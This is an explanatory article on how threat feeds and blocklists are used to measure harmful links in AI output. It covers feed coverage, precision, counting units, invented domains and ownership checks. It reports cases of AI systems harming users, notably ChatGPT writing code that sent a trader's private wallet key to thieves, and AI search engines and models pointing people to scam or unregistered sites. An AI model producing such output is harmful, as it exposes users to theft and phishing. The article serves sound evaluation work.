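# Using threat feeds to judge harmful AI output: what the feeds miss and how to correct for it

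## How threat feeds work and how AI evaluations use them

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of links, domains, addresses or files that its maintainer considers malicious. Web browsers check such feeds to warn people about dangerous pages, and a feed used this way is called a blocklist. Researchers who test AI systems look up the links that a chatbot or coding assistant gives out and report the share listed as malicious. That share depends on the feed as well as the AI system, because a feed can miss a dangerous link, add it too late, or include a harmless one.

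In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT had written for him. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from the published chat. He wanted a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, and the early drafts were harmless. But pump.fun had no official interface through which a program could trade, and once he insisted on that platform, ChatGPT produced code that sent his wallet's private key to an outside service run by thieves. The key gives whoever holds it full control of the funds, and no legitimate service asks for it. He spent several rounds with ChatGPT fixing errors in the script before it ran, and within 30 minutes the wallet was empty.

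Accounts differ on how the address got into the code. Chen and colleagues treat the case as a sign that scam material had entered the model's training data, as does heise online's news report on the loss, *ChatGPT*. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points to a list of sources visible in the victim's screenshot, which suggests that ChatGPT had just searched the web. The search explanation looks more likely, because CryptoSlate reports that the thieves had registered their domain only two months earlier, and Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If GPT-4o was the model behind the chat, it could hardly have memorised a domain registered after that date. An address found by search would put the incident outside what *Scam2Prompt* tests, since the study excludes links from search engines.

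Phishing is fraud that uses a page or message imitating a trusted party to get victims to hand over passwords, payment details or keys. Malware is software written to harm a device, its programs or its users. A URL is the full address of one page or service on the web. A domain is the registered name inside that address, such as example.com, and a single domain can have thousands of URLs. Hosting is providing the server space used to deliver a site's pages to visitors.

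### The life of a feed entry

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) divides a phishing attack, such as one that uses a fake bank login page, into three stages: criminals build the fake site, often from a ready-made kit; they send messages that lure people to it; and they collect and sell what the victims type in. Feeds usually have little chance to detect the page before the messages go out.

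Threat feeds find harmful sites in several ways. Google's *Safe Browsing FAQs* describes daily scans of the company's web index, plus forms anyone can use to report a suspicious site. Google also gets data from Chrome. Pourmohamad and colleagues reverse-engineered the browser and found that it downloads two small machine-learning models, scores each page a user visits, and sends the URL and the page's features to Google when a score passes a threshold.

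Google then scans the site. If it suspects malware, it opens the site in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and checks whether the machine becomes infected. It uses statistical models to detect phishing. Pages that Chrome has reported go through an additional classifier on Google's servers, and outsiders cannot see how that classifier works.

Other feeds rely on people to judge submissions. On PhishTank, a volunteer site, registered members review each submission and vote. According to PhishTank's *FAQ*, the number of votes required depends on the voters' track record but is always more than one. *PhishLang* (2024), a study of a phishing detector, notes that PhishTank displays a reported URL immediately and settles its label later, whereas OpenPhish checks a URL before listing it. An evaluator who counts any URL that appears on PhishTank as a hit is therefore including some that members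 have not yet reviewed.

Once Google decides to list a URL, the entry goes onto its internal list within minutes and takes half an hour on average to appear externally. The people and programs that use a feed then have to get the updated copy. PhishTank publishes new files every hour. Under the older version 4 of Safe Browsing, a typical browser needed 20 to 50 minutes to get the latest list, and Google's *Migration From V4* attributes about 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale copies.

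Version 5 can reverse the default by having the browser hold a list of sites that are probably harmless and check everything else with Google. Google's *Overview* describes two kinds of query, the simpler of which sends the URL itself. The more private one puts the URL into a standard form, computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of the text), and sends only the first four bytes of the hash. Google returns the full hashes of all known threats that begin with those bytes, and the browser looks for a match. Downloaded lists are still available, so two research teams that both use Safe Browsing at the same time can get different results for the same link.

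Feeds also remove entries. The owner of a hacked site can clean it and ask Google for a malware review, and if the new scan finds nothing, Google typically removes the entry within 24 hours. PhishTank's files contain only phishing pages that members have verified and that are still online, according to its *Developer Information*. In one snapshot of its totals, members had verified about 4.2 million pages as phishing, of which 56,093 were online. A researcher who downloads the current file therefore gets a little over 1% of the pages PhishTank has ever confirmed, and a link that was dangerous last month may well be missing.

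Feeds can also list sites that are no longer harmful. In *Does Cisco own PhishTank?*, a post on Cisco's support forum, RussellDymond describes a training college's website that attackers compromised in March 2023. He restored it from a clean backup the same day. About ten months later PhishTank still listed it, and he could not dispute the entry because PhishTank no longer let new users register. This is one person's account, but an evaluation that relied on PhishTank during those months would have marked an AI system's recommendation of the college's website as harmful.

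### Who runs the main feeds

Google's Safe Browsing began in 2005 and, by Google's count, helps protect more than five billion devices. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Opera all use its blocklist. Its API is free for non-commercial use, and commercial customers use a related product, Web Risk. Google requires developers who use the service to tell users that its protection is imperfect and may flag safe sites or miss harmful ones. The public can still report sites, but Google plans to deprecate its method for automated reporting soon. It said this in reply to Ermis (2026), who asked in February, in *Request TRUSTED_REPORTER access for Safe Browsing API reporting (threatHits.create)*, for permission to submit 10 to 100 confirmed phishing links a day.

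Microsoft's equivalent is Defender SmartScreen, which is built into its Edge browser. Edge checks the sites a user visits against a changing list of reported sites. The entries come from user feedback, outside data providers and what Microsoft calls intelligence models. The warning page lets the user report the site as safe or unsafe.

PhishTank belongs to Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco. Its data come mainly from members' reports, with some from outside feeds. Existing members still submit reports, but PhishTank closed registration to new users in 2020 because of abuse. Registration remained closed in June 2026, although the home page still invites visitors to sign up. In a copy of the home page from April 2026, 13 of the 15 most recent submissions came from one member, and all 13 imitated the same Polish marketplace. A test built from that day's entries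 would mostly cover one scam in one country.

OpenPhish depends much less on volunteers. It says that its systems find phishing pages without human involvement, and that a vetting step then compares each URL with a list of trusted domains and with technical records of the site. It sells access to its data. Like PhishTank and Safe Browsing, it was still flagging new phishing pages in early December 2026.

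The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), a non-profit industry consortium founded in 2003, runs an exchange that collects phishing reports from individuals and companies and passes them to paying members. Researchers outside the membership cannot simply download the data, which makes studies that rely on it harder for others to repeat.

VirusTotal, which Google owns, is an aggregator that returns many security vendors' verdicts on a link or file a user submits. PhishTank is one of those vendors, as the college's case shows, so a single hit on VirusTotal may come from PhishTank. Someone who checks both services may therefore see the same verdict twice.

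### From prompt to harm rate

In a feed-based evaluation of an AI system, the evaluator sends prompts to the system, saves the outputs, extracts every link, looks each one up, and calculates the share of outputs that contain at least one flagged link. This share is the apparent rate. The oracle is whatever the evaluation treats as the authority on harm, which can be one feed or several together. "Flagged" means only that the oracle classified the item as malicious. Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on more than 265,000 prompts and got an apparent rate of 4.24%.

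Checking a URL against a feed requires the evaluator to decide what counts as a match. PhishTank's files list individual URLs, so if a model produces a different page on the same criminal domain, a plain text comparison misses it. Matching whole domains catches that page, but it can also flag every innocent customer of a free hosting service because one customer was a phisher. Safe Browsing's private query partly solves this by also checking shortened forms of the address, so that an entry for a whole site covers the pages under it.

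Feeds can serve three purposes in AI evaluations. One is to supply test items. A researcher picks a known scam page from a feed (the seed URL), writes prompts about whatever the page pretends to offer, and checks whether the AI system sends users to that page or a similar one. OpenPhish markets its archive partly for this kind of use, as training or validation data for AI.

Evaluations also use feeds to judge outputs, which is the lookup step above. When a test uses the same feed to supply the seeds and judge the answers, it is good at finding dangers the feed already lists. But if a whole class of scam is missing from the feed, it will be missing from both the questions and the marking.

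The remaining role is live protection for users. Browsers already provide it, and an AI company could too by checking links before the user sees them. Chen and colleagues consider that check necessary but knew of no production model that did it. Live protection complicates the meaning of a harm rate. If Safe Browsing is the judge, the outputs counted as harmful are largely ones Chrome would have warned about, and any harmful outputs it misses reach the user with no warning from that list. Even a listed address does not always trigger a warning, because browser warnings appear when a person tries to open a page or download a file in the browser. The trader's script contacted the thieves' server without using a browser.

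### Recall, specificity and precision

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, each with one link, and a careful check establishes which links are harmful without using feeds. The figures below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful items that the oracle flags, is 40 of 100, or 40%. Specificity, the share of harmless items that it does not flag, is 891 of 900, or 99%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 40 of 49, or about 82%. An evaluator who has only the feed sees only the bottom row and reports an apparent rate of 4.9%, when the true rate is 10%.

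Feeds can also overstate harm. With the same recall and specificity but only 10 harmful links among the 1,000, the oracle flags 4 of the harmful links and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. The apparent rate is then 1.4% against a true rate of 1%, and precision falls to roughly 29%. Even at 99% specificity, most flags can be false when a model rarely produces harmful links.

In the table, 60 of the 951 unflagged links are harmful, so the unflagged column also needs careful reading. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing and ordinary websites, screens its ordinary pages with Google Web Risk and a second service. It describes the pages that pass only as a curated reference class, because new, uncatalogued or misclassified pages can pass both checks.

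Recall is easy to confuse with coverage, the share of a stated collection of known threats that a feed lists. Studies of feeds mostly measure coverage, and the result depends on what the collection contains and when the researchers check the feed. Pourmohamad and colleagues, for instance, found in April 2023 that 10% of phishing pages without evasion techniques were on the blocklist within the first hour and 51% after seven days. Coverage also depends on what people have reported. In the *PhishLang* experiments, detection rates rose significantly after the researchers reported the pages that the feeds had missed.

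Recall, by contrast, depends on the harmful items in a particular AI system's output, so no published coverage figure can substitute for it. A feed might list nine in ten of the bank-login fakes that spread by email and still miss many of the dangerous links a coding assistant produces, which may lead to fake programming services like the one that emptied the trader's wallet.

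## Deciding what counts as a harmful link or file

Measuring recall and precision requires knowing which links are harmful, but studies of AI systems define "harmful" differently. An evaluator may want to know whether a feed lists a link today, whether the link leads to something malicious today, or whether it is likely to harm the person who follows it, and the answers can differ for the same link.

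Chen and colleagues counted a URL as malicious if any one of three detectors, including Google Safe Browsing, flagged it. Their 4.24% is therefore the share of generated programs that contained a flagged URL, and some of those URLs may no longer have been harmful. When the team later tested newer models, it found thousands of flagged URLs that were missing from its starting lists of scams, and many of those sites were offline by the time the team inspected them.

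Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, came closer to measuring harm. They entered 100 lists of keywords from harmful websites into seven AI search engines and judged the links by hand, with feeds as an aid. They rated a response high risk if the answer cited a harmful site without warning the user, and medium risk if the answer cited the site but added a warning or identified the official site. A response was low risk if the harmful site appeared only in the list of pages consulted, which users usually have to click to open.

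The grading changes which product looks safe. ChatGPT Search returned a risky link in 61 of its 100 responses, second-worst after Grok's 69. But only 12 of its responses were high risk, second-best after Doubao's 10. Kimi returned risky links in fewer responses than ChatGPT Search (46), but far more of its responses were high risk (32).

The likelihood of harm is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on who follows the link, when, and what they do next. Files are easier in one respect, because a saved file does not change, whereas the page behind a link can change within hours. An evaluator judging files therefore needs to keep the copy the link delivered on the day of the test.

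The evaluator needs to make all these decisions before choosing a feed, since each feed's maintainer has already made some of them. PhishTank's current file, which leaves out offline pages, suits a study of what is malicious today but is a poor choice for testing whether a model has memorised old scams. Listing, meaning whether a link or file appears in a feed, is the easiest to measure and may be enough for a quick check on a new version of a model, provided the evaluator reports it as listing, not harm.

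### Responses, URLs and domains

The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose an AI system gives 50 answers containing 100 different URLs. Twenty of the URLs are on one scam domain and appear in the same long answer, and the other 80 are on 80 harmless domains. The harm rate is 20% if the evaluator counts URLs, about 1.2% if they count domains and 2% if they count answers.

Real outputs cluster in much the same way. In their tests of newer models, Chen and colleagues found 7,134 flagged URLs on only 1,853 domains when the prompts did not mention a scam site. Counting domains instead of URLs also made their original four models look more similar. All four produced 1,119 of the same flagged URLs, while GPT-4o alone produced 4,713 that no other model did, so the models seemed to produce largely different scams. By domain, the largest group by far was the 2,029 shared by all four.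 Chen and colleagues prefer domains for this comparison because several URLs often lead to the same criminal service.

Counting domains doesn't show how often people encounter them, though. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. At least two of VirusTotal's vendors flagged 439 of the 125,555 domains returned, or about 0.35%. The most frequent tenth of the flagged domains accounted for 59% of all appearances by flagged domains, and one domain appeared 137 times. If the vendors were wrong about that domain, correcting the mistake would reduce the number of flagged domains by one and the number of appearances by 137.

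The rate per answer depends on whether the evaluator includes answers without links. Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses to Zhang and colleagues' queries, so counting only answers with citations would make its rate more than five times as high. Refusals have a similar effect. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark of difficult prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced flagged code for 12.9% of all prompts but for 22.3% of those it completed, because its filters blocked 40% of the prompts. The lower figure is closer to what a user experiences, and the higher one describes the code the model writes when it answers.

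For most questions about danger to users, the response seems the best unit to count, because each response is one occasion when someone might follow a bad link. A count of distinct domains is also useful because it shows whether a high rate comes from many scams or from one.

### Hard cases

A hacked page on an honest site is malicious until the owner cleans it up. Counting by domain would label the whole site malicious, and a lookup after the clean-up may still find the old entry, as with the training college on PhishTank. Luo and colleagues removed sites from their test by hand if the main domain was harmless but hackers had added a page or subdomain. That made the labels cleaner but left a real danger out of the study. An evaluator who keeps these cases needs to judge the exact URL and record the date.

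Dead scam domains are far more common. Chen and colleagues began with two scam lists containing about 307,000 entries and could retrieve readable pages for only 28,570. A model that recommends one of the dead addresses was probably trained on scam material, which matters to someone studying its training data. But a user who follows the link today gets an error message, so counting it as harmful would overstate the present danger. The link could still become dangerous later, because someone else can register the domain once it expires.

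A parked domain has an owner but no real content, and usually shows advertisements or an offer to sell the name. Evaluators might reasonably have ignored these domains a decade ago, since researchers in 2014 found that they sent visitors to malicious sites less than 5% of the time (Krebs on Security, 2025). Infoblox's *Parked Domains Become Weapons with Direct Search Advertising* (2025) reports that about 90% of more than 1,000 visits to a misspelling of a large bank's address ended at scams, malware or unwanted content. The company's researchers made these visits through home internet connections and the Tor anonymity network. Visitors using a commercial VPN saw an ordinary parking page.

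The danger appears much lower for parked domains in general. Lloyd, Cheadle and colleagues (2026), in *ICANN Examines Parked Domains and Zero-Click Redirection*, found some potential for harm in 5.5% of a random sample. The researchers work for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and they did not limit the sample to imitations of famous brands. Infoblox also defined bad content broadly enough to include antivirus subscriptions. An AI system that garbles a bank's address probably produces something closer to Infoblox's example, but neither study sampled addresses from AI output. Both found that the destination depends on the visitor's apparent location and device, so a scan from a data centre may get a harmless page when a home user would not. The evaluator therefore has to specify which kind of visitor to base the judgment on.

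Sometimes the user's prompt already contains the scam address. Chen and colleagues found 3,150 prompts that led all four of their original models to produce flagged code, and 1,991 of these named a known scam URL or domain. They acknowledge that whether a model should refuse such a request is debatable, and they label these prompts separately in their benchmark. GPT-5 produced flagged code for 26.3% of the prompts that named a scam site and 20.6% of the rest, while most of the other models produced it more often for the prompts that named none.

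The user can lose money whether the AI system introduces a harmful address or repeats one, but the system's part in the loss is different. It has led the user into danger in the first case and failed to warn them in the second. A simple link extractor can penalise the right response, because "do not use this site" followed by the address contains a flagged link. It seems best to report introduced and repeated links separately and to check whether the response warned the user.

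Studies differ in how they treat services that are dubious but lawful. Luo and colleagues include gambling and adult content in their definition of harm. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a study of web addresses that language models invent, puts adult content in a separate "high risk" group and treats betting companies as brands that criminals might impersonate. But its malicious category includes grayware, which is unwanted software that is not clearly criminal, such as programs that install advertising. During Infoblox's visits, one page downloaded an installer for Opera GX, a genuine web browser, without the visitor requesting it. Since no definition will satisfy everyone, a study should list the categories it counts and give the rate with and without the disputed ones.

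### Domains nobody has registered

A language model asked for a company's billing portal may make up a plausible address on a domain that does not exist. In a June 2026 study, Unit 42 calls such a domain a phantom domain if someone could register it and use it for an attack. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells URL filtering.

The researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and gave them to two small models released in 2025, which they do not name. The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as the tendency to accept a false premise, so the results are not estimates of what ordinary users would see. The models produced 2.1 million distinct URLs. Unit 42's systems flagged 13,229 as malicious and put another 41,313 in the high-risk group, which also includes parked domains and pages with too little information to judge. A further 809,455 did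 not exist. The harm rate depends heavily on which of these groups one includes:

| Counted as harmful | URLs | Share of all URLs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, without grayware | about 11,400 | 0.53% |
| Flagged | 13,229 | 0.61% |
| Flagged or high risk | 54,542 | 2.5% |
| Flagged, high risk or non-existent | 863,997 | 40% |

The last row includes many addresses that no criminal could take over. Nearly half of the non-existent URLs were invented pages on real websites, where only the site's owner can add a page. Another 39.5% had an invented subdomain, such as "billing" in front of an existing domain. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 URLs, had an unregistered main domain.

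Unit 42 nevertheless reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown because 87,600 URLs cannot contain 250,000 different domains. In one of its examples, the models had put an invented "admin" subdomain on a domain that nobody owned. The subdomain group may contain many more such cases, which could explain the difference. Until Unit 42 clarifies this, the 250,000 figure is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

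The danger is real in at least a few cases. On 8 March 2026 the models produced 13 URLs on an unregistered domain that resembled that of a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March an attacker registered the domain and put up a phishing site that collected card details and identity documents.

A lookup on 8 March could not have flagged those 13 URLs as harmful, because there was no site yet for anyone to report or scan. This is different from listing delay, which begins when a threat appears. If the evaluator is measuring what was malicious at the time of the lookup, "not flagged" was the correct verdict, and even a perfect feed would have returned it. It was a miss only if the evaluator is measuring likely future harm.

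The future risk is more serious when the AI writes code. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes AI-written programs that load a component from an invented domain. Whoever registers the domain later can supply a malicious component, and the developer does not have to click a link or ask the AI anything further. An evaluator can allow for this by checking whether each domain is registered, reporting the unregistered ones separately, and rechecking them later.

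Nobody knows how often an invented domain turns dangerous. Unit 42 says in its summary that it predicted attackers' domains 18 to 51 days before the attackers registered them, and the five such cases it describes range from 23 to 51 days. Five cases are few for a watchlist of up to 250,000 entries. It is also unclear whether the attackers got their ideas from language models. In a sixth case, an attacker had registered an imitation of a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models produced the same name, so people and models may be making the same obvious guesses. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the result, because the study calls ordinary blocklists inadequate and recommends the company's products.

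Even so, the study gives a good reason to measure unregistered domains separately. The two models had similar shares of flagged URLs (0.64% and 0.56%) but very different shares of non-existent URLs (44.6% and 27.5%). A feed lookup would have missed the second difference.

### Checking who owns the link

When a user wants a particular company's website, an evaluator can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the link belongs to that company. Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and removal, reports a test of this kind in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which ThaiCERT covered in *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (3 July 2025). Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, using everyday wording such as saying that the user had lost a bookmark.

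The models gave 131 hostnames (full site names such as login.example.com) on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand. Of the other 33 (34%), 28 were unregistered, parked or without active content, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

These numbers do not establish Netcraft's claim that more than one in three users could be sent to a site the brand does not own. Suppose 100 people ask for the same bank's login page. Ninety get the right address, and the other ten each get a different wrong one. Ten of the 11 distinct domains are wrong, but only 10% of the people received a bad link. To estimate the risk to users, Netcraft would have had to report how often the models gave each address.

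The test does show how much a feed can leave out. None of Netcraft's three groups consists of live phishing pages, so a feed might have flagged nothing in the same output. An ownership check catches a wrong login link even if the domain is unregistered or the phishing page is only minutes old. It also works when a criminal uses a reputable host. Netcraft found that when asked how to log in to the bank Wells Fargo, the AI search engine Perplexity had given a link to a fake page on Google Sites, Google's free website service. The page clearly didn't belong to the bank, but a feed would have caught it only by listing that particular page.

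A feed works better than an ownership check when the danger is on the brand's own domain. If hackers add a malicious page to a bank's real website, the link passes an ownership check, but a feed may list it. Feeds also work for requests that have no single rightful owner. In the trader's case, Chen and colleagues report that honest outside companies did offer programming services for pump.fun. An ownership check would have rejected them along with the thieves.

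A link to a site the brand doesn't own isn't necessarily harmful either. The five unrelated businesses in Netcraft's test would probably have confused a customer without stealing a password. Some companies also use outside providers for their login pages, so the evaluator needs a complete list of each brand's approved addresses to avoid false alarms. For login questions, it makes sense to run both checks and report the results separately. Open-ended coding tasks often have no official address to compare with, so the evaluator has to rely on feeds, a check that each domain exists, and human review.

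## Choosing feeds by how much they cover

An evaluator who relies on feeds needs to know how much each one misses. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful links on the internet, so researchers measure coverage against a smaller collection of known threats. Coverage is the share of that collection that the feed also lists, or |F ∩ R| / |R|, where F is the feed and R is the collection. Published figures for Google Safe Browsing range from 10% to 51%, and much of that variation comes from which collection the researchers used and how long they gave Google to react.

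### Three ways to measure coverage

The easiest way to measure a feed's coverage is to check what share of a second feed's entries it contains. This takes only two downloads and a program to match them. The result is accurate if the second feed is close to a random sample of all threats, drawn independently of the first, but feeds seldom are. Suppose 1,000 phishing pages are online, 500 easy to find and 500 hard. Feed A lists 400 of the easy pages and none of the hard ones, so it covers 40%. Feed B lists 300 easy pages and 50 hard ones. If A lists 80% of B's easy pages, as it does of easy pages overall, it has 240 of B's 350 entries, so its coverage measured against B is 69%.

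The bias can also make a feed's coverage look too low. Two feeds that specialise in different scams will each score poorly against the other, even if each covers its own type well. A's score also falls when B lists a harmless page by mistake, because leaving that page out of A is correct but counts as a miss.

Researchers can avoid this by finding threats themselves. *Anansi* (2026), a system for investigating job scams that arrive by message, found 135 scam websites, and Safe Browsing listed 15.6% of them. *TIBlender* (2026) gathers warnings from social media. It compared 4,914 domains and URLs with PhishTank, which listed 227 of them (4.6%).

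Collections like these don't inherit a feed's blind spots, but they include only the scams people notice and post about, and some of the posts may be wrong. The PhishTank comparison also required an exact match after some tidying of the text, so it counted a miss if PhishTank listed a different page on the same scam domain.

In the third method, researchers put harmless imitations of phishing pages online and check whether the lists pick them up. *PhishFarm* did this in 2017 and 2018 to see how ten anti-phishing organisations responded to reports of such pages. *PhishTime* followed the lists of Google, Microsoft and Opera in desktop and mobile browsers for a year. The researchers know exactly how many pages there are, which gives them the denominator for coverage, and exactly when each page went up.

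Researchers who plant test pages also decide how hard the pages are to detect, which largely determines the result. The 51% that Pourmohamad and colleagues measured after seven days is for plain pages. Pages that used cloaking, which means showing scanners something harmless, stayed largely unblocked. Planted pages also have no victims to report them. When the same team ran the experiment in May 2020, Google listed the pages mainly if the researchers had reported them, so the method may measure how a feed handles reports more than what it finds unaided.

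### How much phishing the lists contain

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent comparisons, checks Google Safe Browsing against another feed, the APWG's exchange. It compares 286,237 phishing URLs gathered from the exchange over five months with Safe Browsing's entries from the same period. Safe Browsing listed 52,696 of the URLs, or 18.41%. Google is not an APWG member, so the two sources are more independent than most pairs of feeds.

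The team also checked seven other lists. The table separates links that lead straight to the phishing page from links that forward the visitor to another address. The percentages are shares of all 286,237 URLs.

| List | Direct links | Redirecting links |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Safe Browsing | 11.44% | 6.97% |
| OpenPhish | 3.33% | 2.50% |
| malware-filter | 1.26% | 0.84% |
| Phishunt | 0.27% | 0.20% |
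| Phishing Army | 0.26% | 0.15% |
| Phishing Database | 10 URLs | 9 URLs |
| PhishStats | 1 URL | 0 |
| PhishTank | 0 | 0 |

I would be slow to accept the bottom rows at face value, and so should anyone choosing a feed.

PhishTank usually has tens of thousands of live entries, yet it matched none of the URLs. The malware-filter list matched fewer than half as many direct links as OpenPhish alone, even though *Phishing URL Blocklist*, which appears to be its project page, lists OpenPhish as a source, along with PhishTank, Phishunt and Phishing Database. Differences like these could arise if Lee and colleagues compared files of domains with full URLs, or downloaded some lists less often than others. They don't explain the zeros, which are weak grounds for dropping PhishTank from a test.

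The 18.41% depends heavily on how Google handled two brands, because imitations of Facebook made up 27% of the collection and imitations of the US Postal Service another 11%. It also counts every listing during the study, including the many that came after the page had gone offline, so the share of pages that Google listed in time to warn anyone was lower.

In February 2026 the security company Norn Labs published its own count, in which Safe Browsing had flagged 41 of 254 sites, or 16%. The sample is so small that even if the sites were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 21%. Norn Labs also sells a rival product, so it benefits from a low number, and it checked each site at the moment of discovery.

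Timing probably matters most. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, an early study, tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the lists caught under 20% of the pages at first, but 12 hours later they covered 47–83%. Safe Browsing might well have flagged more of Norn Labs' sites the next day.

A larger count from October 2026 gave almost the same result. *ReDence* (2026) covers about 4,000 websites in 17 scam categories, and Chrome blocked 16.3% of them at the first check. Microsoft's SmartScreen blocked 15.2% and Norton Safe Web blocked 20.1%.

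| Source | What Safe Browsing was up against | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|
| Lee and colleagues | Phishing URLs from the APWG, any listing in five months | 18.4% |
| *ReDence* | Scam websites of 17 kinds, first check | 16.3% |
| Norn Labs | 254 sites, checked at discovery | 16.1% |
| *Anansi* | 135 job-scam websites | 15.6% |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues | Plain planted pages, first hour | 10% |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues | Plain planted pages, seven days | 51% |

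Four of the six figures are close to one in six, but that agreement is partly luck. Lee and colleagues gave Google months to list a page, while Norn Labs checked immediately. Most of the *ReDence* sites were not designed to steal passwords, and the lists did far worse on those than on ordinary phishing. A different mix of scams or a later check would have made the figures differ more. The counts do support a weaker claim, that Safe Browsing on its own misses most of the scam pages other people find, at least in the first hours.

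### Malware lists

Malware lists have had less attention, and one of the most detailed studies is now 12 years old. Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014), in *Paint it Black*, ran more than 300,000 malware samples in an isolated system and recorded the domains the programs contacted for instructions or further downloads. They looked for these 1,689 domains, from 13 malware families, in 15 public lists and four lists run by antivirus companies. Totalled across the families, the public lists together contained about 25% of the domains and the antivirus lists about 90%.

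Much of the public lists' coverage comes from one malware family, Citadel, which steals banking details. Citadel had its own public list after Microsoft acted against it in 2013, and the public lists contained 89% of its domains. Without Citadel, their coverage falls to about 16%. Of 417 domains for Sality, a family known since 2003, the public lists contained 1.2% and the antivirus lists 82%. The antivirus companies may have had an advantage here, since they could have analysed many of the same malware samples.

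A list's size was a poor guide to its value. The largest public list, UrlBlacklist, had 127,745 domains, but 72% of them were no longer registered, so it is more useful for studying memorised scams than for finding current threats.

In a newer test, *BotScan* (2026) probed the internet for servers that criminals use to control hijacked devices and found 183 live ones. At least one vendor on VirusTotal flagged 144 of them (79%). URLhaus, a free feed of addresses that distribute malware, listed 132 (72%), and IBM's X-Force service rated only 30 (16%) as malicious. *BotScan* labels the other 153 "benign" for X-Force, but it applies that label to anything below a certain risk score, so IBM may have had no information about them.

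In the *TIBlender* comparison, URLhaus had just 3 of 787 domains and URLs from social media, or 0.4%, compared with 72% of the *BotScan* collection. *BotScan* matched the IP addresses of live servers, whereas *TIBlender* looked for exact matches to domains and URLs taken from posts about malware. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the feed's recall on a coding assistant's output.

Feeds usually list files by their hashes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared eight such feeds over almost eight months. The largest added 944,257 hashes, and more than 99.99% of those the team could compare were in none of the other seven. The team looked up a sample of 80,000 on VirusTotal, where about half were listed but not flagged as malicious by any vendor. Li and colleagues suggest that the feed, which came from Facebook's threat-sharing platform, may focus on threats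 to Facebook that most vendors don't look for. Many of the entries could also be harmless, and the lookup can't show which explanation is right.

A hash feed can recognise a known malicious program that a chatbot tells someone to download, but it will almost never recognise one that the chatbot has just written. A hash identifies one exact file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. The evaluator therefore has to run or inspect newly written code.

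### Overlap between feeds and what paid feeds add

When every feed misses a lot, using several helps only if they list different things, which they mostly do. Li and colleagues also examined 47 feeds of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Among the malware feeds, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The team found much the same pattern in data it had collected from most of the same feeds two years earlier.

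Feeds that overlap little can still be mostly accurate, even when they miss most of the threats they are meant to cover. Li and colleagues compared feeds that list machines scanning the internet for weaknesses with records from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that logs any attempt to contact them. The telescope had recorded 85% of the addresses in the feeds, but the feeds together listed less than 2% of the 20.7 million scanners it recorded.

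Overlap percentages also depend on which feed is the denominator, so they are of little use unless the denominator is given. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors and found 44 shared entries over five months. Those 44 were 13% of the first vendor's entries but 1.3% of the second's, because the second feed was about ten times as large.

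The two vendors' feeds overlapped little even for the 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. The average overlap was 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for IP addresses and 4.0% for domains. Less than 1% of the paid entries appeared in any of four open feeds, but the open feeds contained only IP addresses, so this comparison doesn't cover phishing links.

If two vendors share almost nothing, a customer who buys the second feed gets almost entirely new entries. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that paid feeds add little coverage, although *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites it as a sign that they do. Bouwman and colleagues read it as a sign that each vendor sees only a small part of the attackers' activity, which seems more reasonable.

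New entries are useful to an AI evaluation only if a model might produce them. The two vendors reported mainly on attacks against governments, armed forces and financial companies. A chatbot is unlikely to send someone to a spy group's control server, so feeds of this kind would probably add few hits to a consumer test. The leading vendors also charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that poor coverage bothered them less than wasted time. They valued small, carefully selected feeds that raised few false alarms. An evaluator might also value such feeds, because false flags can outnumber correct ones when harmful outputs are rare.

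A cheaper option is to collect the blog posts, advisories and threat reports that security companies publish for free. In the 2026 case-control study, for which no feeds were bought, this material added 29.6 percentage points of coverage. The study concerns critical infrastructure, and the gain may be smaller for consumer scams, but using the reports requires only the time to extract the addresses.

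### Why a lookup can disagree with the browser

A lookup interface only reports whether an address is on a list. The browser that uses the list also runs other checks, so the two can give different answers for the same link. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome's on-device scoring of pages can trigger a warning before the address reaches the blocklist. Those warnings never appear in a lookup, but they are fairly rare, as the on-device check detected only 14% of phishing websites in the team's tests.

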